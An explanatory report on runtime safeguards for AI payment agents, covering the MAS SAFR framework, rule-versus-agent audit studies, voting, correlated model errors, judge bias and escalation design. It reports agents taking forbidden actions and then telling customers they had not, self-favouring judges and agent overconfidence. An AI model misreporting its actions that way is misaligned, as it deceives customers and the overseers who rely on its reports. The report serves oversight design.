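The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR, on 3 July 2026. Eight financial and payments companies helped to develop it, including JPMorganChase, HSBC, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The framework places a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its components, which work together roughly as follows:

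1. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. Software confirms that the request comes from a registered agent.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply from a "controls repository", which holds the institution's policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and customers' instructions.
4. A "disposition engine" compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: execute the action, execute it but flag it for monitoring, send it to a person, or refuse it.
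5. An audit log records the decision. Software can add entries to the log but can't alter old ones without leaving evidence.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that influence the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. The first two would make "execute but flag" a poor choice for a supplier payment, because the money would leave before anyone looked at the flag.

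Boksic reports that SAFR's authorisation checks and exposure limits are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, but that its checks on the quality of the agent's evidence are often probabilistic. The white paper also warns that an attacker could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but internally consistent record of its work. Boksic's employer sells software that monitors agent traffic, which gives him a commercial interest in this problem, but the warning is sound. The payment company's checking program should look up the purchase order itself instead of relying on the agent's claim to have done so.

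An institution can install the checkpoint in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. Either the agent produces a governance record before each action, or a gateway intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway is harder for the agent to skip if it is the only route to the bank, but it may receive only the request, without the reasons and evidence behind it.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations, and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. In August, MAS told Singapore's parliament that its separate AI risk guidelines, which it was still finalising, would cover agents.

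Evidence of SAFR's effectiveness is also thin. The MAS announcement in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026) says that companies have applied the framework to payments, wealth management and client work, but gives no error rates. Hsu and colleagues point out that a checkpoint controls whether each action may proceed but doesn't give customers or regulators a description of everything the agent may do. Their formal statement of an agent's scope is meant to provide one.

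### Rules against agents in a tax audit

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, November 2026) compares fixed rules with agents by the money their mistakes would cost. Theodoro and Theodoro generated a year of accounts for invented Brazilian companies, planted errors in them, and had agents and rule-based programs audit them. A missed error cost the expected fine under Brazilian law, which for some errors depended on the chance of a tax audit. A false alarm cost 250 reais in wasted staff time.

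In the first study, the agents could run a program of fixed tax rules at any time, and their instructions mentioned it. Running that program alone and reporting everything it flagged cost an average of 9,140 reais per company. The two main agents cost 12,331 and 13,955 reais, although the difference between the first agent and the program could have been due to chance. In roughly 40% of attempts, the agents used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything.

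The rules found 93% of the errors they were designed to detect, and the better agent found 58%. The agent also found 58% of the errors that required judgement, such as personal spending recorded as a business expense, while the rules found none of those. The agent was therefore useful, but only if the rules ran every time, and adding its findings to their full output would have cut the cost to 5,073 reais.

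For the second study, Theodoro and Theodoro ran the rules automatically before the agent started and added scanned documents of varying quality. Later, they wrote a stronger set of rules that included text recognition and four more accounting checks. The table shows the average cost per company, in reais.

| Auditor | Clean scans | Slightly degraded | Badly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39,086 | 39,086 | 39,086 |
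| Original rules | 15,719 | 15,719 | 15,719 |
| Best agent, after the original rules | 5,699 | 6,447 | 5,986 |
| Strong rules, no agent | 108 | 1,858 | 4,937 |

The strong rules had a lower average cost than every agent at all three levels of scan quality. Their lead over the best agent was clear on clean and slightly degraded scans, but on badly degraded ones it could have been due to chance.

The test favoured rules in some ways. The planted errors used predictable phrases that a short text search could find, and the researchers wrote the strong rules after seeing results on the same companies. The agents in the second and third studies also ran on small, cheap models.

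A third study tested different ways of combining rules with a model on 60 new companies. With badly degraded scans, the strong rules alone cost an average of 4,514 reais per company. Adding an agent lowered the average to 3,835, but that difference could have been due to chance, and the combination cost more than the rules alone at 45 of the 60 companies. The agent added nine correct findings and 123 false alarms. The cheapest arrangement used the same model only to transcribe each page and used the rules for the auditing. It cost an average of 682 reais, the same as the strong rules on clean scans.

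Fixed rules can miss errors that appear in a form they weren't written for. In a test that changed the wording of some errors after the rules had been set, an agent beat the strong rules by an average of 7,514 reais per company. All of that advantage came from 15 errors in delivery stamps with an unfamiliar date format, which the agent found and the rules missed. Without those errors, the rules cost an average of 927 reais less than the agent, a difference that could have been chance. The agent found only 20 of the 45 errors where the meaning of the wording had changed. A payment check should therefore stop the payment when it can't read a date, because a rule that skips unreadable fields will miss every error in them.

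Theodoro and Theodoro treat none of the work as confirmatory. They call the first study exploratory because agents could open a file describing the planted errors. The comparisons in the second are exploratory because they revised the agents after examining results on the same companies. The third is exploratory because the program that verified the answers could find only 121 of the 123 planted errors, which broke a condition they had set in advance.

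The success of the transcription arrangement is the most useful result for the payment company, though it needs confirmation. It suggests using the model to read a blurred invoice and ordinary software to decide whether the figures justify a payment.

### The same model in different software

The software around a model can also affect how well the model follows rules. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated retail bank with a 40-section manual based partly on EU law. A harness is all the software around a model, including the orchestrator. Four models each handled 156 customer cases in five harnesses:

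- a pipeline that looked up the facts in advance and asked the model for one structured decision
- a loop in which the model chose its own tools, with the manual in front of it
- the same loop, but with the manual available only through a search tool
- the same loop with a long customer history added
- the same loop with a second copy of the model reviewing each action

Across all four models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged from 87.3% with the search tool to 92.1% with the reviewer. For one Qwen model, the range was wider, from 82.1% to 93.6%, which was enough to move it from last place to first. One of the DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference. The statistical test of whether the effect varies between models was inconclusive, but the Qwen result is reason enough for a bank to retest a model after any change to the harness.

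Failed searches may explain some of the differences. Agents broke rules in 17.1% of cases when the search tool failed to find the relevant section of the manual, compared with 10.3% when it found one. A company can avoid this problem by having the orchestrator supply the relevant rules every time.

Huyut had expected the pipeline to prevent steps in the wrong order, such as giving out account details before verifying the customer's identity. But when the models had the manual, they made no such mistakes in the ordinary loop either. This is weak evidence against enforcing the order in software, because an error rate of about 2% could still produce no errors in 144 cases.

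Every harness did badly on rules that involved counting days. Customers had 14 days to withdraw from a loan, and the models handled only 67% to 71% of these cases correctly. None of the harnesses counted the days in code, and the simulated bank carried out every action the agent requested. A hard check that compared the two dates would have blocked the late withdrawals. The models were mid-sized and ran with reasoning turned off, so stronger ones may count days more accurately, but ordinary software already does this perfectly.

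Huyut also compared what the agents did with what they told customers. In 26% of the violations, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer that it hadn't. This analysis was exploratory and relied on two language models as judges, with a human check. The finding gives the payment company good reason to base its reconciliation on the bank's records, since an agent may report a payment as blocked after the money has gone.

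### The 20 wrong payments that get through

The invented company's hard checks stop 80 of the agent's 100 wrong payments in a typical month. The breakdown is also invented.

| Error | Made by the agent | Stopped by hard checks | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 57 | 47 (typed fields 7, arithmetic 15, matching 25) | 10 |
| Same invoice paid twice | 38 | 30 (unique key) | 8 |
| Wrong payee | 5 | 3 (comparison of bank details) | 2 |
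| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

A clerk corrects those 80 and pays them by hand. The checks also stop some correct payments, for instance after a price rise, and these rejoin the queue once a clerk clears them. The agent's queue then contains 9,920 payments, of which 20 are wrong, or about one in 500. The error budget allows one wrong payment, so the remaining safeguards have to catch 19 of the 20.

These 20 are harder to find than the 80 because most of the checks compare records, and in these cases the records agree. Five of the errors come from facts that aren't in any record, like the receipt in the plant manager's van. For most of the others, the evidence exists but no rule checks it. The deposit may appear only in an old email, or a reissued invoice may have "replaces our earlier invoice" in small print. Or an invoice may have no bank details, and the agent may have matched it to a supplier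 with a similar name.

The company could make its rules stricter by stopping any payment that matches another to the same supplier for the same amount in the past 60 days. This might catch six of the eight remaining duplicates, but it would also stop rent, subscriptions and repeat orders. If those make up 5% of the correct payments, clerks would have to review 495 false alarms a month to find six errors, or more than 80 for each error.

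The company also cannot assume that a reviewer will do as well on these 20 as on wrong payments in general. If a reviewer catches 80% of the agent's errors when there are no other checks, the same rate would leave four of the 20 uncaught, but that rate applies only if the reviewer and the software tend to miss different errors. A reviewer who compares the invoice with the purchase order and the supplier record repeats comparisons that these payments have already passed.

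## Repeating and cross-checking the model's work

After the hard checks, 20 wrong payments a month still reach the company's reviewers. The company could try to catch some of these earlier by running the agent several times on each invoice, or by having a second model check its work. Neither method costs much, because the agent only fills in a form, and ordinary software can compare two forms field by field before any money moves. But repeated runs catch only errors that vary from run to run, and a second model will miss any error it makes too.

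### A million moves without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a language model to make every move correctly. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

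Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The next call started fresh from that position, so no call included a long record of earlier work.

For each move, software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, without trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Nearly all moves needed only a few rounds of voting, though one took 18.

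### The arithmetic of the vote

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is the worst case, because wrong votes split among several answers build a lead more slowly. Suppose also that the votes are independent and that voting stops when one answer leads by *k* votes.

Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones. Its probability is *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse, we get a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ*p*ʷ. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever the value of *w*. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, so the same ratio gives the right answer's overall odds, and

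chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the chance of a wrong result is about (1/99)³, or one in 970,000, and the vote takes just over three answers on average. The invented company's agent gets 99% of payments right, so if its errors were independent from run to run, voting on each payment would leave about one wrong payment every eight years.

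An error rate of one in 970,000 would still give only about a one-in-three chance of solving a million-move puzzle perfectly. But requiring one answer to lead by three votes reduces GPT-4.1 mini's error rate from roughly one in 1,000 moves to about one in a billion.

### Errors that return on every run

Suppose that 10 of the agent's 100 monthly errors recur on every run, including the five that come from facts missing from the records. Voting can remove nearly all of the other 90, but those 10 would remain even if the winning answer needed a lead of 30 votes, because each extra run would repeat the same wrong payment.

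Voting would also remove many errors that the hard checks already stop. Together, they would leave between five and ten wrong payments a month, including the five with missing facts, which neither catches. The company should keep planning for 20 until it has measured this overlap on its own invoices.

The model repeated some errors even on the puzzle. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong in both of two runs. But in the full solution, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if its errors were independent. Discarding long and malformed answers reduced the number of these moves.

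Recurring errors are much more common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so agreement was a very weak sign that the model was right. A payment agent that is right 99% of the time should look much better on average, but that average mostly reflects easy invoices. Disagreement between runs can still be a good reason to send an invoice to a person.

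### Different models, same mistakes

A second model from another developer may make the same mistakes as the first, because models learn from similar text and some questions are hard for all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

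The effect on a near-zero target can be severe. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two checkers are both wrong:

chance both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If two agents each get 1% of payments wrong independently, both are wrong on one payment in 10,000, which is the company's error budget. In tests of 15 open models on true-or-false claims, the correlation for written answers averaged 0.25. With that correlation, both agents would be wrong on about 26 payments in 10,000. Software would catch the cases where they filled in different wrong forms, so 26 is an upper limit on the number of wrong payments that get through.

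Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families helps, this time by reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A company choosing a checker should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who developed it.

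Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The benchmark counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, even on items where many disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, which are less likely with something like an invoice total.

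A vote also cannot choose an answer that no model gives. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of picking among their answers could score above 94.8% on that test. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 17, which would also make every model appear wrong.

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

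#### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers found decades ago that people working separately can still make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs. The Airbus A310's flap controls used two such programs and disconnected if the outputs differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version ran on a million test cases. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. Given the versions' individual failure rates, two or more should have failed together on about 126 cases if their failures were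 independent, but this happened on 1,255 cases.

The shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others handled only one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program.

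Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had tested only one application. They had originally concluded that an estimate could overstate reliability if it assumed that the versions fail independently, but they hadn't claimed that extra versions were useless.

### When the steps are too small

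In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried single-step calls and a lead-by-three vote on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of red pieces and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding into a gap or jumping over each other. With 13 pieces of each colour, the solution takes only 195 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini never completed it with this method.

The model's errors were concentrated on a few hard moves, which it got wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but left out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer has only a 23% chance of winning a lead-by-three vote, by the formula above. If a wrong answer wins, the next call receives a board with a missing piece and no record of the earlier board, so it can't correct the error.

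LEAD gives the model more context when needed. Software first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they don't, it prompts for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards sequences that contradict moves already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. Continuing past a hard move can reveal an inconsistency that isn't visible in that move alone.

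| Pieces of each colour | Single steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16% solved | 56% solved |
| 13 | 0% solved | 76% solved |

At 13 pieces, LEAD used between four and five times as many tokens. It also accepts a wrong move if all the first replies agree on it. A program that counted the pieces would take less computation to catch a missing one.

The hard moves differed considerably between models, so a second model could help with copying errors like these, even though models make many of the same errors on general knowledge questions. For the payment agent, the main lesson is to keep the original invoice available at every step. If the agent prepares the payment using only the account number extracted earlier, it cannot detect a misread digit.

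### Why an invoice is harder than a puzzle

For both puzzles, the prompt contained the full position and a working strategy. Meyerson and colleagues point out that their experiment tested only whether a model could carry out a known plan. They also acknowledge that a short program can solve Towers of Hanoi. A company with a task that well defined should usually write a program instead of using a model.

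An agent processing invoices has fewer guarantees that it will have the facts it needs. Its prompt doesn't identify which old email mentions the deposit on the pump motor, and running the agent again can't recover a fact that no record contains.

Voting is better suited to small reading tasks, such as copying a number from a blurred scan, where the evidence is on the page and ordinary software may struggle. Even then, the company should vary the input between runs, for example by scanning the invoice again or rewording the instructions. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts so that one particular wording doesn't cause the same error each time.

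### A second model as judge

A second model can judge the finished form instead of repeating the work. In the accounting test described earlier, Benchek and colleagues used a judge that agreed with human experts on 97.1% of criteria. It wrongly passed answers on 28 of the 867 criteria they had failed, or 3.2%. A judge that missed 3.2% of the company's 20 remaining wrong payments would leave fewer than one a month, which would meet the error budget. But the judge in the test had criteria written by experts who knew the right answers. A payment judge would have to work out the right amount itself, and could make the same mistake as the agent.

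Judges are also more lenient towards their own model's work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. The last column shows how many times more often each judge wrongly passed its own model's failures than those of unrelated models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Leniency towards its own failures |
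|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 times |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. Still, a company that chose it for its 97% accuracy and then had it check GPT-5's own work would get much less protection than it would expect from that figure. In a separate test, a majority vote among five judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

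Much of this apparent favouritism may come from the difficulty of the questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often favoured that answer too. On average, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they reproduced. The cause makes little difference to the payment company, because a judge that finds the same invoices hard as the agent does will still miss the agent's errors.

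The company can at least hide which model filled in the form. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models rate selections of story constraints, which reveal no writing style. The models' preference for their own selections disappeared when the selections had no labels, and returned when a label named the judge as the author, even if the label was false. Hiding the name may not be enough for longer text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers too high, by 1.22 places on average, and knowing who wrote the answers didn't explain it. A payment form has little style to recognise, so hiding the name should work better there.

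### What makes a second check independent

A second check is most useful when it can catch errors the first one missed. A judge given only the agent's form and summary will probably approve $5,000 for the pump motor and miss the deposit, so the company should also give it outside evidence, such as the supplier's statement. To catch the plant manager's card purchase, the company might need the card issuer's statement or a call to the manager.

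The company can also have the second model list every invoice, deposit and credit from the supplier without seeing the agent's answer, instead of asking it whether $5,000 is correct. Ordinary software can then recalculate the balance and compare it with the form. This avoids leading the second model towards $5,000, but it still fails if neither model finds the deposit.

Another inexpensive test is to ask a model about a claim and its opposite in separate calls. If it accepts both "the deposit has been deducted" and "the deposit has not been deducted", one answer must be wrong, so the test needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in writing, depending on the models and data. In the rest, at least one model also rejected the true claim, so its answers were consistent but wrong.

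Before relying on any of these checks, the company should test them on real errors that got past its hard checks. Overall accuracy would be misleading because only 20 of the 9,920 payments in the queue are wrong, so a judge that approved every payment would be 99.8% accurate.

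## Writing the rules that send cases to people

After the hard checks, the invented company's agent has 9,920 payments in its queue each month, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer still has to approve every one. At three minutes each, the reviews take about three employees. The company could instead let the agent release routine payments and give people more time for the doubtful ones. Escalation means sending a case from the agent to a person because it meets a stated condition, called a trigger.

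The company's triggers pick out 1,000 payments a month, which contain 14 of the 20 errors. The other six errors go out without review. To learn how many errors the triggers miss before relying on them, the company can run them for a few months while reviewers still check every payment, then count the errors in the payments the triggers would have let through.

### Seven kinds of trigger

The table shows how many payments each trigger escalates in a typical month. A payment that meets several conditions counts only under the first. The rules and figures are invented.

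| Trigger | The company's rule | Payments | Wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Overseas transfer | 60 | 0 |
| Amount | Above $20,000 | 500 | 1 |
| Novelty | One of a supplier's first three invoices | 150 | 3 |
| Failed check | Same supplier and amount as another recent payment, or no bank details on the invoice | 140 | 5 |
| Disagreement | Two runs of the agent fill in different forms | 60 | 3 |
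| Low confidence | Score below a set threshold | 70 | 1 |
| Request | A supplier or employee asks for a person | 20 | 1 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 14 |

The first two triggers limit the damage from an error, since money sent overseas may be harder to recover, but they find few errors.

Whether a supplier is new matters because the company tested its agent mostly on suppliers it already knew. The failed checks in the table are too weak as evidence to block a payment outright, but they give the reviewer something specific to look for. Standing approval for fixed rent and subscriptions reduces false alarms.

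Disagreement between runs picks up errors that vary, and low confidence can pick up problems for which nobody wrote a rule.

A request can supply facts that no record contains. The plant manager who bought the pump motor with a company card could ask the accounts department to hold the supplier's invoice. This works only if the manager remembers and knows whom to ask. Four of the six undetected errors come from missing facts like this one. In lending, a request may also be legally binding, as with the right to human intervention under European law.

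### Why fixed triggers come first

The company should write its fixed triggers before it considers confidence scores. Engineers and auditors can verify a fixed rule directly, and it gives the same result after the provider replaces the model. A confidence score comes from the same model that makes the errors, so an agent that misreads a smudged 8 as a 3 may give the 3 a high score.

Confidence scores should therefore only add cases to the reviewer's queue. If a high score could release a payment that another trigger had flagged, one overconfident answer would override a working safeguard.

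The orchestrator should apply the triggers, because an agent that decides when to ask may not ask. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes human checkpoints as points where the software pauses for permission, clarification or other input. This design constrains the application without relying on agents to restrain themselves.

Fixed triggers catch only the problems somebody anticipated. Reviewers also spend half their time on cases sent by the amount trigger, where they find one error. To judge whether that is worthwhile, the company needs to compare the cost of these reviews with the loss they prevent.

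### What a review is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so the company should escalate when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

A careful review takes seven and a half minutes, which costs $5 at $40 an hour. If the reviewer catches three errors in four, *d* is 0.75. The average payment is $5,000, but the company usually recovers 80% of a misdirected one, so *L* is $1,000. The threshold is then 5 / 750, or about 0.7%.

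Reviewing 1,000 payments costs $5,000. If 1% of them are wrong, the reviewer catches seven or eight of the ten errors and saves about $7,500. If 0.5% are wrong, the reviewer saves about $3,750, which is less than the review costs.

The idea goes back to Chow (1970), whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* examined pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that, in Chow's model, a system should decline when its expected loss from answering exceeds the fixed cost of declining. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models. They express the threshold as a minimum confidence of 1 − *c*/*L*, which would be 99.5% for the payment company if its reviewers caught everything. A rule that escalates only payments below 90% confidence would let the agent act on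 a payment at 90%, where the expected loss is $100, twenty times the cost of a review.

#### What the reviewer changes

The formula assumes that a reviewer never turns a correct payment into a wrong one. If reviewers made this mistake on 1% of the correct payments they saw, the threshold would rise from 0.7% to about 2%, because most of the payments they see are correct.

The effect is much larger when the person redoes the work and discards the agent's answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for this case, where a junior agent hands the task to a more senior one. If the senior is right 75% of the time and the costs are the same as above, the junior should hand over a finished task only when its own chance of being right is below 74.5%. The company's reviewers should therefore check the agent's form against the documents and change it only when they find a reason to.

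The value of *d* also varies between errors. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe a line of research called learning to defer, in which a system hands a case to an expert when the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking is lower than the system's own expected loss. The most uncertain cases aren't always the best ones to escalate. If nobody in accounts knows about the plant manager's card purchase, a reviewer who sees only the invoice will approve it too, and the $5 spent on the review will be wasted.

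The loss *L* grows with the size of the payment, which supports the amount trigger. If the company loses a fifth of each misdirected payment, and 0.2% of the payments in its queue are wrong, a review pays for itself on any payment above about $17,000, which is close to the $20,000 limit.

Before the company had hard checks, 1% of payments were wrong and, by the formula, reviewing every payment was worthwhile. With 0.2% wrong, reviewing all 9,920 would cost nearly $50,000 and save about $15,000.

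### When the error budget is stricter than the cost

The cost rule minimises expected cost, but it doesn't limit the number of errors. Suppose 1,000 payments each have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Reviewing one of them saves $2.25 on average and costs $5, so the rule leaves them all to the agent. About three of them would be wrong, but the company's error budget allows only one wrong payment a month.

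To stay within the budget, the company has to set its threshold below 0.3% and review these cases anyway. The reviews cost $5,000 and catch about 2.25 errors, so the company spends roughly $2,200 to prevent each $1,000 loss.

This may still be sensible, because a wrong payment can also damage the company's relationship with a supplier or alarm its auditor, and an *L* of $1,000 covers only the missing money. But if the directors can't name any such harm, they should loosen the budget, because they are paying more to avoid errors than the errors cost them.

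The current rules don't meet the error budget even if reviewers catch all 14 of the wrong payments they see each month, because another six go out without review.

### What a confidence score has to do

To apply a threshold of 0.7%, the company needs an estimate of *p* for each payment. The simplest source is the agent's stated confidence, which can be accurate in two separate ways.

**Calibration** is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. If the agent is 99% confident about each of 1,000 payments, it should be right about 990 of them.

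**Discrimination** is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that separates them perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5.

An agent could give every payment in the queue a confidence of 99.8%. Those scores would be well calibrated, since 20 errors in 9,920 payments is about 0.2%, but they wouldn't help the company choose which payments to review. Another agent might give 70% to every correct payment and 60% to every wrong one. Its scores would be badly calibrated, but a reviewer could find all 20 errors by checking only the payments scored at 60%.

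Poor calibration is also much easier to fix. The company can compare old scores with results and relabel 70% as 100%. Relabelling can't improve the order of the payments, so it doesn't help with an agent that gives right and wrong answers the same scores.

A **risk-coverage curve** shows what the ordering is worth. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles alone, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, the company ranks its payments from most to least doubtful, then works out the risk as it escalates more of them. Its whole set of triggers might give these points, which are also invented:

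| Payments escalated | Coverage | Errors left with the agent | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 0.20% |
| 500 | 95% | 10 | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 6 | 0.07% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 2 | 0.04% |

If the company picked payments at random, the risk would stay near 0.20% in every row. The first 500 escalations remove ten errors, while raising the number of escalations from 1,000 to 5,000 removes only four more.

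Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share that any method must escalate to reach a target. If the error rate is *μ* and the target is *α*, it is

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

For the payment company, that comes to 19 payments, the number of errors above the budget. The company escalates 1,000 payments and still misses six errors, so its problem is the ordering. On harder tasks, even a perfect ordering leaves people with a lot of work. In Kotte's tests, one large model made errors in 24% of cases when extracting names from text. To meet a target error rate of 10%, it would have to pass at least 15.6% of cases to people.

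### Do agents know when they are wrong?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 software tasks. They then gave each finished solution to a fresh agent built on the same model and asked it to estimate the probability that the solution was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
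| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates removed nearly all of their calibration error. But the AUROCs are barely better than random guessing would give, and rescaling can't raise them. Estimates that the models made before any attempt at the task had slightly better AUROCs, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's confidence.

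Prompting the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. With the ordinary prompt, the agents were at least 70% confident in 72% of the failed solutions, and the new prompt cut that to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions almost equally, so the agent got no better at ranking good solutions above bad ones. AUROC, which measures that ranking, rose for the other two models, but with only 100 tasks, chance could also explain the increase.

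These models failed most of their tasks, while the payment agent succeeds 99% of the time, so their overconfidence figures don't apply directly to it. Rabanser and colleagues also found that discrimination improved in newer models on customer-service tasks, which resemble supplier payments more than open-ended web research does. On the research tasks, it got worse in some of the most recent models.

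Lin and colleagues compared an agent's stated confidence with a program that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions by looking up articles, its confidence ranked the runs better than the step count did. But the model was overconfident at every step, even though it answered more of the questions correctly than a smaller model did. In a simulated household, the step count was informative but an open model's stated confidence wasn't.

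The payment company's threshold has to separate confidences as close as 99.5% and 99%. In 1,000 payments, the company should expect five errors at 99.5% and ten at 99%. Seven errors would fit either rate, so the company would need thousands of labelled payments to learn whether its agent is right 99.5% of the time when it reports that confidence.

#### Leaving the decision to the agent

A company could skip the score and let the agent choose between acting and escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on tasks that included loan approvals and content moderation. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case, then found the threshold accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. For GPT-5-mini, the threshold was 53%. For two other models it was above 100%, so the fitted line had them escalating most cases even when the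 prediction was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on some moderation cases.

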